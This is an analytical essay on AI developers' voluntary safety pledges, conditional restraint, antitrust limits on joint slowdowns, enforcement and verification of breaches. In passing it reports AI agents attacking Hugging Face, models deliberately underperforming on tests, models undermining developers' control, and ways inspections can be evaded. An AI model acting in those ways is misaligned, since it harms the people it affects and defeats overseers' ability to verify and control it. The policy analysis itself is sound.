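In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the parameters someone would need to copy a model. A year later, sixteen companies had made commitments. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues published scores for all sixteen in 2025. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

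OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero. A company that scored zero may have kept its precautions secret, so the score does not prove that its security was poor. But a company risks little of its reputation by breaking a promise that outsiders cannot check.

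At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by a few others, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Companies generally had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause, so it would have been hard to show that any of them had broken the promise to stop.

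The first assessment measured what companies disclosed, and the second measured the quality of their written plans, so a low score in the second does not mean that a company broke a promise. Neither can show how often a company held back a dangerous model because of its pledge.

The White House and Seoul pledges are now mainly of historical interest. The companies meant the White House commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, but the next administration took a different approach. The Accord of September 2026 is now the main voluntary pledge to the White House. California law and the EU's code of practice now include the central duty from Seoul, to publish a safety framework.

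Anthropic keeps its documents for legal compliance separate from its voluntary policy. The company says this keeps the policy focused on the most serious risks. Mowshowitz takes the separation as evidence that a developer can write one document for the law and another that it means to follow.

### Conditional promises

An unconditional promise of restraint binds a developer whatever its rivals do. It reassures partners most, but it leaves the developer exposed if nobody follows. A conditional promise binds the developer only if a stated event occurs or others also restrain themselves.

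Suppose developers A, B and C each lose 10 for every month they exercise restraint. One developer's restraint also gives all three developers 4 a month each.

| Number that restrain | Each that restrains gets | Each that races gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −6 | 4 |
| Two | −2 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | – |

Restraint is worthwhile only if all three take part, so each promises to restrain itself as long as the other two do. But if all three race, none of them breaks its promise, because the other two have not restrained themselves. They could wait for one another indefinitely.

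Developers who are waiting for each other to restrain can stop waiting if their promises differ slightly. Suppose A restrains whatever the others do, B restrains once one other developer does, and C restrains once two others do. A starts, B follows A, and C follows them both. If B had also required two others, neither B nor C would have restrained, and A would have lost 6 a month by restraining alone.

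A first mover can limit its loss with a deadline. A could restrain itself for one month and continue for the other eleven only if B and C join. It would give up 6 for the chance to gain 22, so the offer is worth making if A thinks they are at least 27 percent likely to join. If A had to wait two months for an answer, it would give up 12 for the chance to gain 20, and the likelihood would have to be at least 60 percent. A first step should therefore be short. The example assumes that A can catch up if the others refuse, which may not be true if a rival takes its customers in that month.

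The three could also sign at the same time, under a clause that binds nobody until all three have signed. Each commitment would then depend on signatures, which anyone can check, and nobody would have to stop work first. This clause would not remove the later temptation to cheat. A member that secretly went back to racing would save 10 a month and lose 4, so the agreement would still need a deposit or some other penalty.

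### Developers' safety policies

Developers' safety policies used to contain promises that did not depend on rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which required the company to pause training if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

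Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. An appendix to the July 2026 version contains three promises that depend on what competitors do.

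| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it does |
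| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That is not necessarily a doubling, and Anthropic itself decides whether AI has crossed the threshold.

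The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic (2026) also said in an April note that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But this freedom gives partners no assurance, because a company that had promised nothing would have it too.

OpenAI and Google adopted conditional clauses earlier. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google was less specific in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework,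 saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

All three companies had signed the Seoul pledge, which did not depend on what rivals did. Their later clauses let each company strengthen or relax its safeguards when the others do. One developer's good example can spread this way, but one careless release can also give the rest a reason to do less. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment is valuable because it would at least give other developers and the public a chance to object.

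### Whether lone restraint makes sense

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful developer may also lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind, because the public would soon get a similar model from a less careful developer anyway.

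The weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it at once, and most developers think they are more careful than their rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the old promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would do harm or whether rivals would follow. If the company had always meant the promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so in 2023.

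In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself. He credits the company for saying so openly, since silently breaking the promise later would have been worse.

Anthropic probably could not have kept an unconditional promise to pause through a long race, and partners who relied on it would have been badly disappointed. But the new promises are hard to use because their conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement of its competitors, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. A better clause would name the competitors that count and let an outside body decide whether they had met the condition.

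A promise is also easy to break if its author can rewrite it first. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It records the changes and has disclosed some of its own lapses, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. But it can publish a new version on the same day that version takes effect.

In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that a security standard had to withstand, eight days before it released its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that a few employees able to steal a model did not greatly affect the risks the standard covered. That may be right, but outsiders had little time to challenge it. An agreement could require members to give 90 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, except for urgent security fixes.

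### Amodei's three steps

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei tried to restart coordinated restraint after these retreats. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because of the speed of progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting all training.

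The first of his three steps is for every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The third is for democratic governments to seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

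Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the first step, but he did not make a comparable promise to slow down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's general idea. Outlook India reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

The two companies had partly carried out the first step by December. Anthropic already had METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

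Some of this access is temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, whereas Amodei had called for ongoing access. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which makes it easier for outsiders to see where the programme falls short. Mowshowitz wrote in December that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

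Progress on the second step was mostly limited to proposals. Amodei's November essay gives an early outline of legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and impose a wider duty to pace progress. Anthropic said it had taken first voluntary measures in this direction and hoped to formalise them. On the third step, Amodei welcomed the incident channel between the United States and China, which obliges neither country to slow down.

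The first step probably went furthest because a company can admit evaluators and keep training, so Anthropic could act without waiting for OpenAI. The limits in the second step would put the first company to adopt them at a much greater disadvantage, so they are more likely to need a law or an agreement that companies sign at the same time.

Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. This promise does not depend on rivals, but it does depend on a belief that nobody outside the company can check. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Other developers would then know whether Anthropic is waiting for them to stop or would want to continue even if they did.

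## What competition law forbids and what public law can enforce

Rival developers that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, even if they are sincerely worried about safety. A government can remove this obstacle by permitting the agreement. It can also impose the same duties on every developer, so that none has to rely on a rival's promise.

### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

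The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pact on the pace of AI development as a limit on output. Suppose two developers would each release a better model in March, for fear of losing customers to the other. If they agree to wait until September, their customers spend another six months paying for the older model.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument, because a defence under the Sherman Act cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would also be asking a court to accept less competition for the sake of safety, even if they wanted time to understand a dangerous product rather than higher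 fees.

A joint slowdown can also delay safer products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the case ended in a settlement.

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that limit "technical development", unless they bring progress that consumers share in, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a technical standard for the shape of a tank's filler neck.

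### Sharing findings and agreeing on pace

A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, makes a similar distinction for AI. Sharing incident reports, model weaknesses and ways to defend against attacks resembles sharing cybersecurity information, which regulators have long accepted. Discussing release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation is much riskier. In the examples below, the items in the right-hand column are not always illegal, but a drafter should get legal advice before including anything like them.

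| Subject | What developers can usually share | What comes closer to an illegal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a safeguard | How the attack works and how to block it | A promise that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed the flaw |
| Safety tests | Methods and results | A minimum score that every rival must reach before release |
| An incident | What happened and how to contain it | How long each company will pause |
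| Safety research | A joint project and its results | Limits on each company's other research |

A developer that learns of a danger from a rival can lawfully stop its own work if it makes that decision alone. The legal risk begins when the rival says it will wait until June and asks whether the developer will do the same.

A developer's promise to pause if its competitors do is legally risky because it looks like an offer to make a pact. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude even when no competitor accepted them. A promise is safer if it depends on something other than competitors' behaviour, such as a test result or a regulator's order.

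An evaluator that works inside several developers could accidentally help them coordinate. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos accused of fixing room rates by giving private data to the same software company. A federal appeals court revived the case in July, partly because each casino allegedly knew that its rivals were supplying data too. Another appeals court, whose region includes California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case in 2025. An evaluator can reduce the risk by never passing release dates or training plans from one developer to another.

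Benefits reserved for members can also raise competition concerns. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its rules let members keep their competitors out. One critic, the commentator aicentral, cites an argument in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could break the Sherman Act because its members get exclusive access to a powerful model. An agreement is easier to defend if any developer that meets published safety conditions can join.

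### The lawful routes

Developers that want more certainty can use several legal routes, which protect them to different degrees.

| Route | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must apply the rule of reason | The same, and lower damages | Probably not |
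| Business-review letter | A statement of the Justice Department's current intentions | None, though it may persuade a court | Only if the department accepts the plan |
| The 2014 cybersecurity statement | General reassurance about sharing technical information | None, though it may persuade a court | No |
| New agency guidance | Depends on its terms | None, though it may persuade a court | Possibly |
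| Statutory exemption | As much as Congress grants | As much as Congress grants | Yes |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. A plaintiff who wins a competition case can normally recover three times the loss, but only the actual loss if the companies notified the Justice Department and the FTC of the project within 90 days.

However, the act mostly does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research. Developers could use it to build a shared test for dangerous behaviour, but probably not to limit one another's training runs. The act also gives some protection to organisations that set technical standards, but not to the companies that take part.

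Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department said it did not intend to challenge a platform on which companies could share reports of cyberattacks. The department can later change its mind, and the letter does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The procedure suits a lasting arrangement better than an emergency pause, which might end before the department replied.

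The US Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covers warning signs of attacks and defensive measures, not prices, output or business strategy. It would be a good model for sharing AI incident reports but offers little help with an agreement to pause AI development.

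New guidance could fill some of this gap. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were still working on the replacement. By early December there was no sign of published guidance on AI safety agreements. The Justice Department did announce guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors should judge companies' own compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

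A statutory exemption would give the firmest protection, because courts would have to follow it in private lawsuits too. Informal government support is not enough. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials knew of and approved their scheme to keep petrol prices high. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity without authority from Congress. A president's signature on a voluntary accord would not protect a joint slowdown either.

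Congress has exempted from competition law some agreements that the government arranges. In 2020, for example, the Defense Production Act let medical companies coordinate supplies during the pandemic. But this exemption is meant to help companies prepare for emergencies and increase supply, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to slow AI development.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had asked the government to mediate between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

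FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both stricter rules and permission to cooperate. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading companies might be protecting themselves from new rivals. The concern is reasonable, because an audit that a large developer can easily afford may be too expensive for a small one, and leaders that set the pace together would have less reason to fear being overtaken. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request "a ruse".

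The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was leading its antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, but he offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. He pointed to the 2014 statement as a possible model.

Two former enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

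Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar position in November. They opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick answers to requests for business-review letters. One worried that agencies would have to weigh safety against competition, which they are not qualified to do and which the 1978 engineers' case may forbid. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly.

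Khan and Kanter are persuasive about sharing safety findings, since the law already allows most of it, but less persuasive about a pause. Each developer may lawfully pause alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma none will. The companies' case for an exemption is therefore strongest for a joint pause, which competition law treats most severely. Regulation would address both sides' concerns better than an exemption, because it could slow every developer without letting the leaders choose the pace. Developers may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint requests to government since 1961.

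### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the deal will make their subscriptions less valuable.

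The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together that competition is too dangerous, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

They will have to prove that an agreement existed. Four executives publicly liked the same idea, but they may not have promised one another anything, and Musk doubted that research would slow. The July statement is also ambiguous evidence, because its signatories were asking the government to act.

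The plaintiffs must then show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed a separate case in which consumers said Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. They had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. In an AI case, a finished model that a developer had held back could be such evidence. A developer that is open about its restraint should therefore record that it made the decision alone, and why.

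The case has moved slowly. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and send its part of the dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to allow the separation. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

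Developers also face the opposite demand. On 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies, including these four, from developing more advanced models. If a court ordered a halt, the companies could obey it without any agreement among themselves.

### Punishing a broken promise

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a public promise. The agency has to show that a company said something likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter that affects their choices. Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2012 by accepting a legal order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly breaking that order. As with Facebook, a first deception usually leads to an order, and a company risks large fines only if it then violates the order.

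A safety pledge is harder to enforce than a privacy promise. Even if the pledge is precise enough for the FTC to show a breach, the agency must show that customers cared about it. It is also hard to argue that a company deceived anyone if it openly changed its policy before acting on the new version. A pledge is easier to enforce if it appears where customers will see it.

A lawsuit over Claude subscriptions shows why it matters where a company makes a statement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, customers accused Anthropic of exaggerating how much usage its expensive plans allowed. Anthropic pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website, but a judge found them too far removed from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case. Customers may struggle to base a claim on a safety promise in a long policy document, because few of them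 have read it.

States can act under their own laws. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in November. Eight other states sued in October, seeking to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models follow human values. If the states win, a court could impose the inspection or restraint that a voluntary agreement leaves to the company.

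Illinois will require audits from 2028. A developer can let a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator expire when the findings become embarrassing, but it cannot end a legal duty so easily. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors can see.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking their duties under the EU's AI Act or refusing to provide documents or access to a model. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties.

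Even the maximum fine may be too small to stop a very profitable breach. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If it had a 60 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €0.9 billion, so it might still break a duty to gain €2 billion. Losing access to the European market for several months could cost it much more than the fine.

Another advantage of these duties over a pact between developers is that they apply even to companies that never signed anything. Each company also owes the duty to a public authority, so it does not need to coordinate with its rivals.

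### When the government changes its mind

State backing strengthens a promise only to the extent that the state is willing to enforce it. In the earlier example with ten parties, a member gained 7 by leaving an agreement. A legal penalty of 10 would keep the member in if it were certain that the government would impose the penalty. If it saw only a 60 percent chance of that, the expected penalty would be 6, which is less than the gain, so leaving would be worthwhile. A member might therefore break a promise before an election because it expects the next government to drop the case.

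Legal permission to cooperate can also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of certain information about cyber threats between companies from competition law. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it in November, again with a short deadline. In between, companies could not rely on the exemption for new exchanges.

Agency support may depend on who is in charge. Gail Slater left as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in February 2026. By April, Omeed Assefi was acting head. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he was open to "creative solutions" but said the division was watching how AI companies shared information. By September, Woodward was leading the division and offering meetings, but the president had already nominated Adam Candeub for the job. A developer that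 relied on a friendly conversation with one division head could not be sure the next would agree.

Courts do not always protect a developer from its own government. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in March. But Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that an appeals court in Washington rejected the company's parallel challenge on 25 September, finding that the defence secretary had acted reasonably in calling Claude a supply-chain risk. Another appeal was still in progress in October.

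A change of government can also strengthen enforcement. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* notes that Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won control of Congress in November. New legislation could still fail or face a presidential veto, so members should not weaken their own arrangements in the hope that a law will replace them.

A drafter can limit this dependence by keeping promises that need government permission separate from those that do not. If an exemption expires, the members would have to end any joint limit on training and each decide for itself again, but they could still exchange incident reports and admit evaluators. Duties imposed by several governments are also harder to remove than duties imposed by one, because a developer that sells in Europe must still answer to the European Commission after the United States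 changes its policy.

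## Detecting a breach before it pays

A penalty deters a developer only if the other members discover the breach before the developer has gained more than it stands to lose. How soon they must discover it depends on how much the developer gains from each month of secret cheating and how much it cares about later months.

### How long a breach can run

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers chose once. Suppose instead that they choose every month, and that each restrains itself until it discovers that the other has not. From then on, both race. Five quantities matter:

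- *T*, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a month when it secretly races and the other restrains.
- *R*, the reward for cooperation, is what it gets in a month when both restrain.
- *P*, the breakdown payoff, is what it gets in a month when both race.
- *d*, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 next month is worth today. If *d* is 0.95, the developer values 100 next month as much as 95 now.
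- *m*, the detection lag, is the number of months a breach runs before the other developer discovers it.

A developer that keeps the agreement gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. One that cheats gets *T* for *m* months and *P* in every month after that, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵐ) + *P* *d*ᵐ]/(1 − *d*). Cancelling 1 − *d* and rearranging gives the condition for keeping the agreement:

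*d*ᵐ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the earlier table, *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or one-half. If *d* is 0.95, *d*ᵐ stays above one-half for about 13.5 months, so a breach that the other developer would find within a year isn't worth starting. If *d* is 0.85, *d*ᵐ stays above one-half for about 4.3 months.

The lag has to include the time the other developer needs to respond. If that developer needs two months to study the evidence and restart its own training, it must discover the breach two months sooner than if it could respond immediately.

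Inspectors also can't promise to find a breach by a fixed date. If they have the same chance, *q*, of finding it each month, the agreement is worth keeping when *q* is at least (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)/[*d*(*R* − *P*)]. In the example, that is 5.3 percent a month if *d* is 0.95 and 17.6 percent if *d* is 0.85. Several weak checks can together reach the higher figure, since four independent checks that each have a 5 percent monthly chance of finding the breach have a combined chance of 18.5 percent. But if all four rely on the same falsified records, together they are no more likely to find the breach than one of them alone.

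### When the race may soon be decided

The discount factor depends on a developer's impatience and on how likely it thinks the race is to end soon. Once the race is over, the developer gains nothing more from the agreement. Suppose it values money next month at 99 percent of money today. If it sees a 4 percent chance each month that someone will win the race for good, its discount factor is about 0.95. If it sees a 14 percent chance, the factor is about 0.85. That drop alone can cut the tolerable lag from over a year to about four months.

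The formula also assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once the other developer starts racing. But a secret training run may leave the cheat with a better model and with knowledge that nobody can take back. If that lead brings it 2 a month after the breakdown instead of 1, the tolerable lag at a discount factor of 0.95 falls from 13.5 months to 7.9. If the lead brings it 3 a month, as much as it had under the agreement, any lag at all makes cheating worthwhile. A longer breach probably also brings a larger lead, which shortens the tolerable lag further.

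The condition therefore suits promises where the other members can still respond after a breach, such as a promise to admit inspectors. If the promise is not to build something that would give a permanent lead, members have to detect preparations to build it, such as a stock of undeclared chips.

### What members can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides the task of governments checking an AI agreement into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that owners are using AI chips as declared, and that nobody is using other chips in secret. The second is usually harder, because the inspectors don't know where to look.

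In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each verification method would take to design and put in place. They have low confidence in most of the estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. With less political support, even the methods that seem ready could take much longer.

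| Promise | Close to ready | Needs development | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| To declare all chips and data centres | A registry and chip counts (under 1 year), joint monitoring of entrances (under 2 years) | Chips that report their own location (2–4 years) | International inspectors, with help from chip makers and intelligence agencies |
| Not to carry out a large training run | Limits on connections between chips, power readings checked against known work (under 2 years) | Secure processors attached to chips (2–5 years), a data centre that both sides trust | Inspectors with access to the data centre |
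| To test the model it actually uses | Inspectors who watch the tests | Sealed computing that proves which model ran (1–4 years) | Testing institutes and private evaluators |
| To deploy models only with agreed safeguards | Repeated tests of public models, interviews with staff | Reliable monitoring of every running copy | Evaluators, regulators and, for hidden use, intelligence agencies |

#### Chips and data centres

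Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Satellites can spot a large building under construction, but probably can't tell whether it will house AI. Developers are also increasingly able to spread one training run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. The millions of chips already in use are harder to count, since nobody has kept a central record of them.

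Inspectors could visit declared data centres, check a random sample of serial numbers, and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from several servers, because the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. This method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, since another machine could then answer in its place.

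#### Training runs

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can prove what the chips did for 95 percent of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 3 million chip-hours would take more than eight months if it used only the unexplained time. But ten such data centres working together could finish it in under a month, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across all of a member's sites.

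A chip owner can show what its chips did by keeping a log of their jobs and letting inspectors repeat a random sample. If the owner has disguised a forbidden run as 100 ordinary jobs, inspectors who repeat 3 percent of all jobs have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. They need a data centre that both sides trust to do this, and getting one may be the most difficult part.

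Monitoring power use is less intrusive but easier to evade, because a developer could disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted some loss of speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first watch the approved work, with temporary access to the code, and record its power use. They could then leave, and ask to see the code again only if the readings changed.

#### Evaluations and deployment

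A test result is of little use if the developer tests one model and uses another. Sealed computing, in which part of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved, could help by producing a fingerprint of the model. If the fingerprint from the test matches the one from the version in use, the models are the same. However, existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government with physical access. The method also can't show that the test was any good, and a model may deliberately perform badly on it, or its developer may make it do so.

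Public deployment is much easier to check than use inside the company, because an evaluator can use the model and repeat earlier tests. To check internal use, inspectors have to know about every running copy and confirm that each one has its safeguards on, which is realistic only if the developer keeps the model weights in a few closely guarded data centres.

#### Staff and spies

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work alone. Three are technical and still need substantial research: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, and governments could use these with little preparation.

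Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it and when they are less loyal. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each is 1 percent likely to report it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that someone reports it is about 15 percent a month. That would deter a developer with a discount factor of 0.95, but not quite one with a factor of 0.85. If only 50 people know, the chance is about 4 percent a month, which would deter neither. But a state can choose loyal staff and threaten them all, so their decisions may not be independent.

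### Embedded evaluators

These methods can count chips well but reveal little about what goes on inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the company. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring, which a test of the model doesn't cover.

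The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how long it can take to get evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. They were also investigating a known incident, and an unreported breach would be harder to find.

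By December 2026, METR's staff were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. The terms of these arrangements vary a lot and affect what an evaluator could discover about a broken promise.

#### Access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the research group's staff can work with a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), selected safety tests, and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

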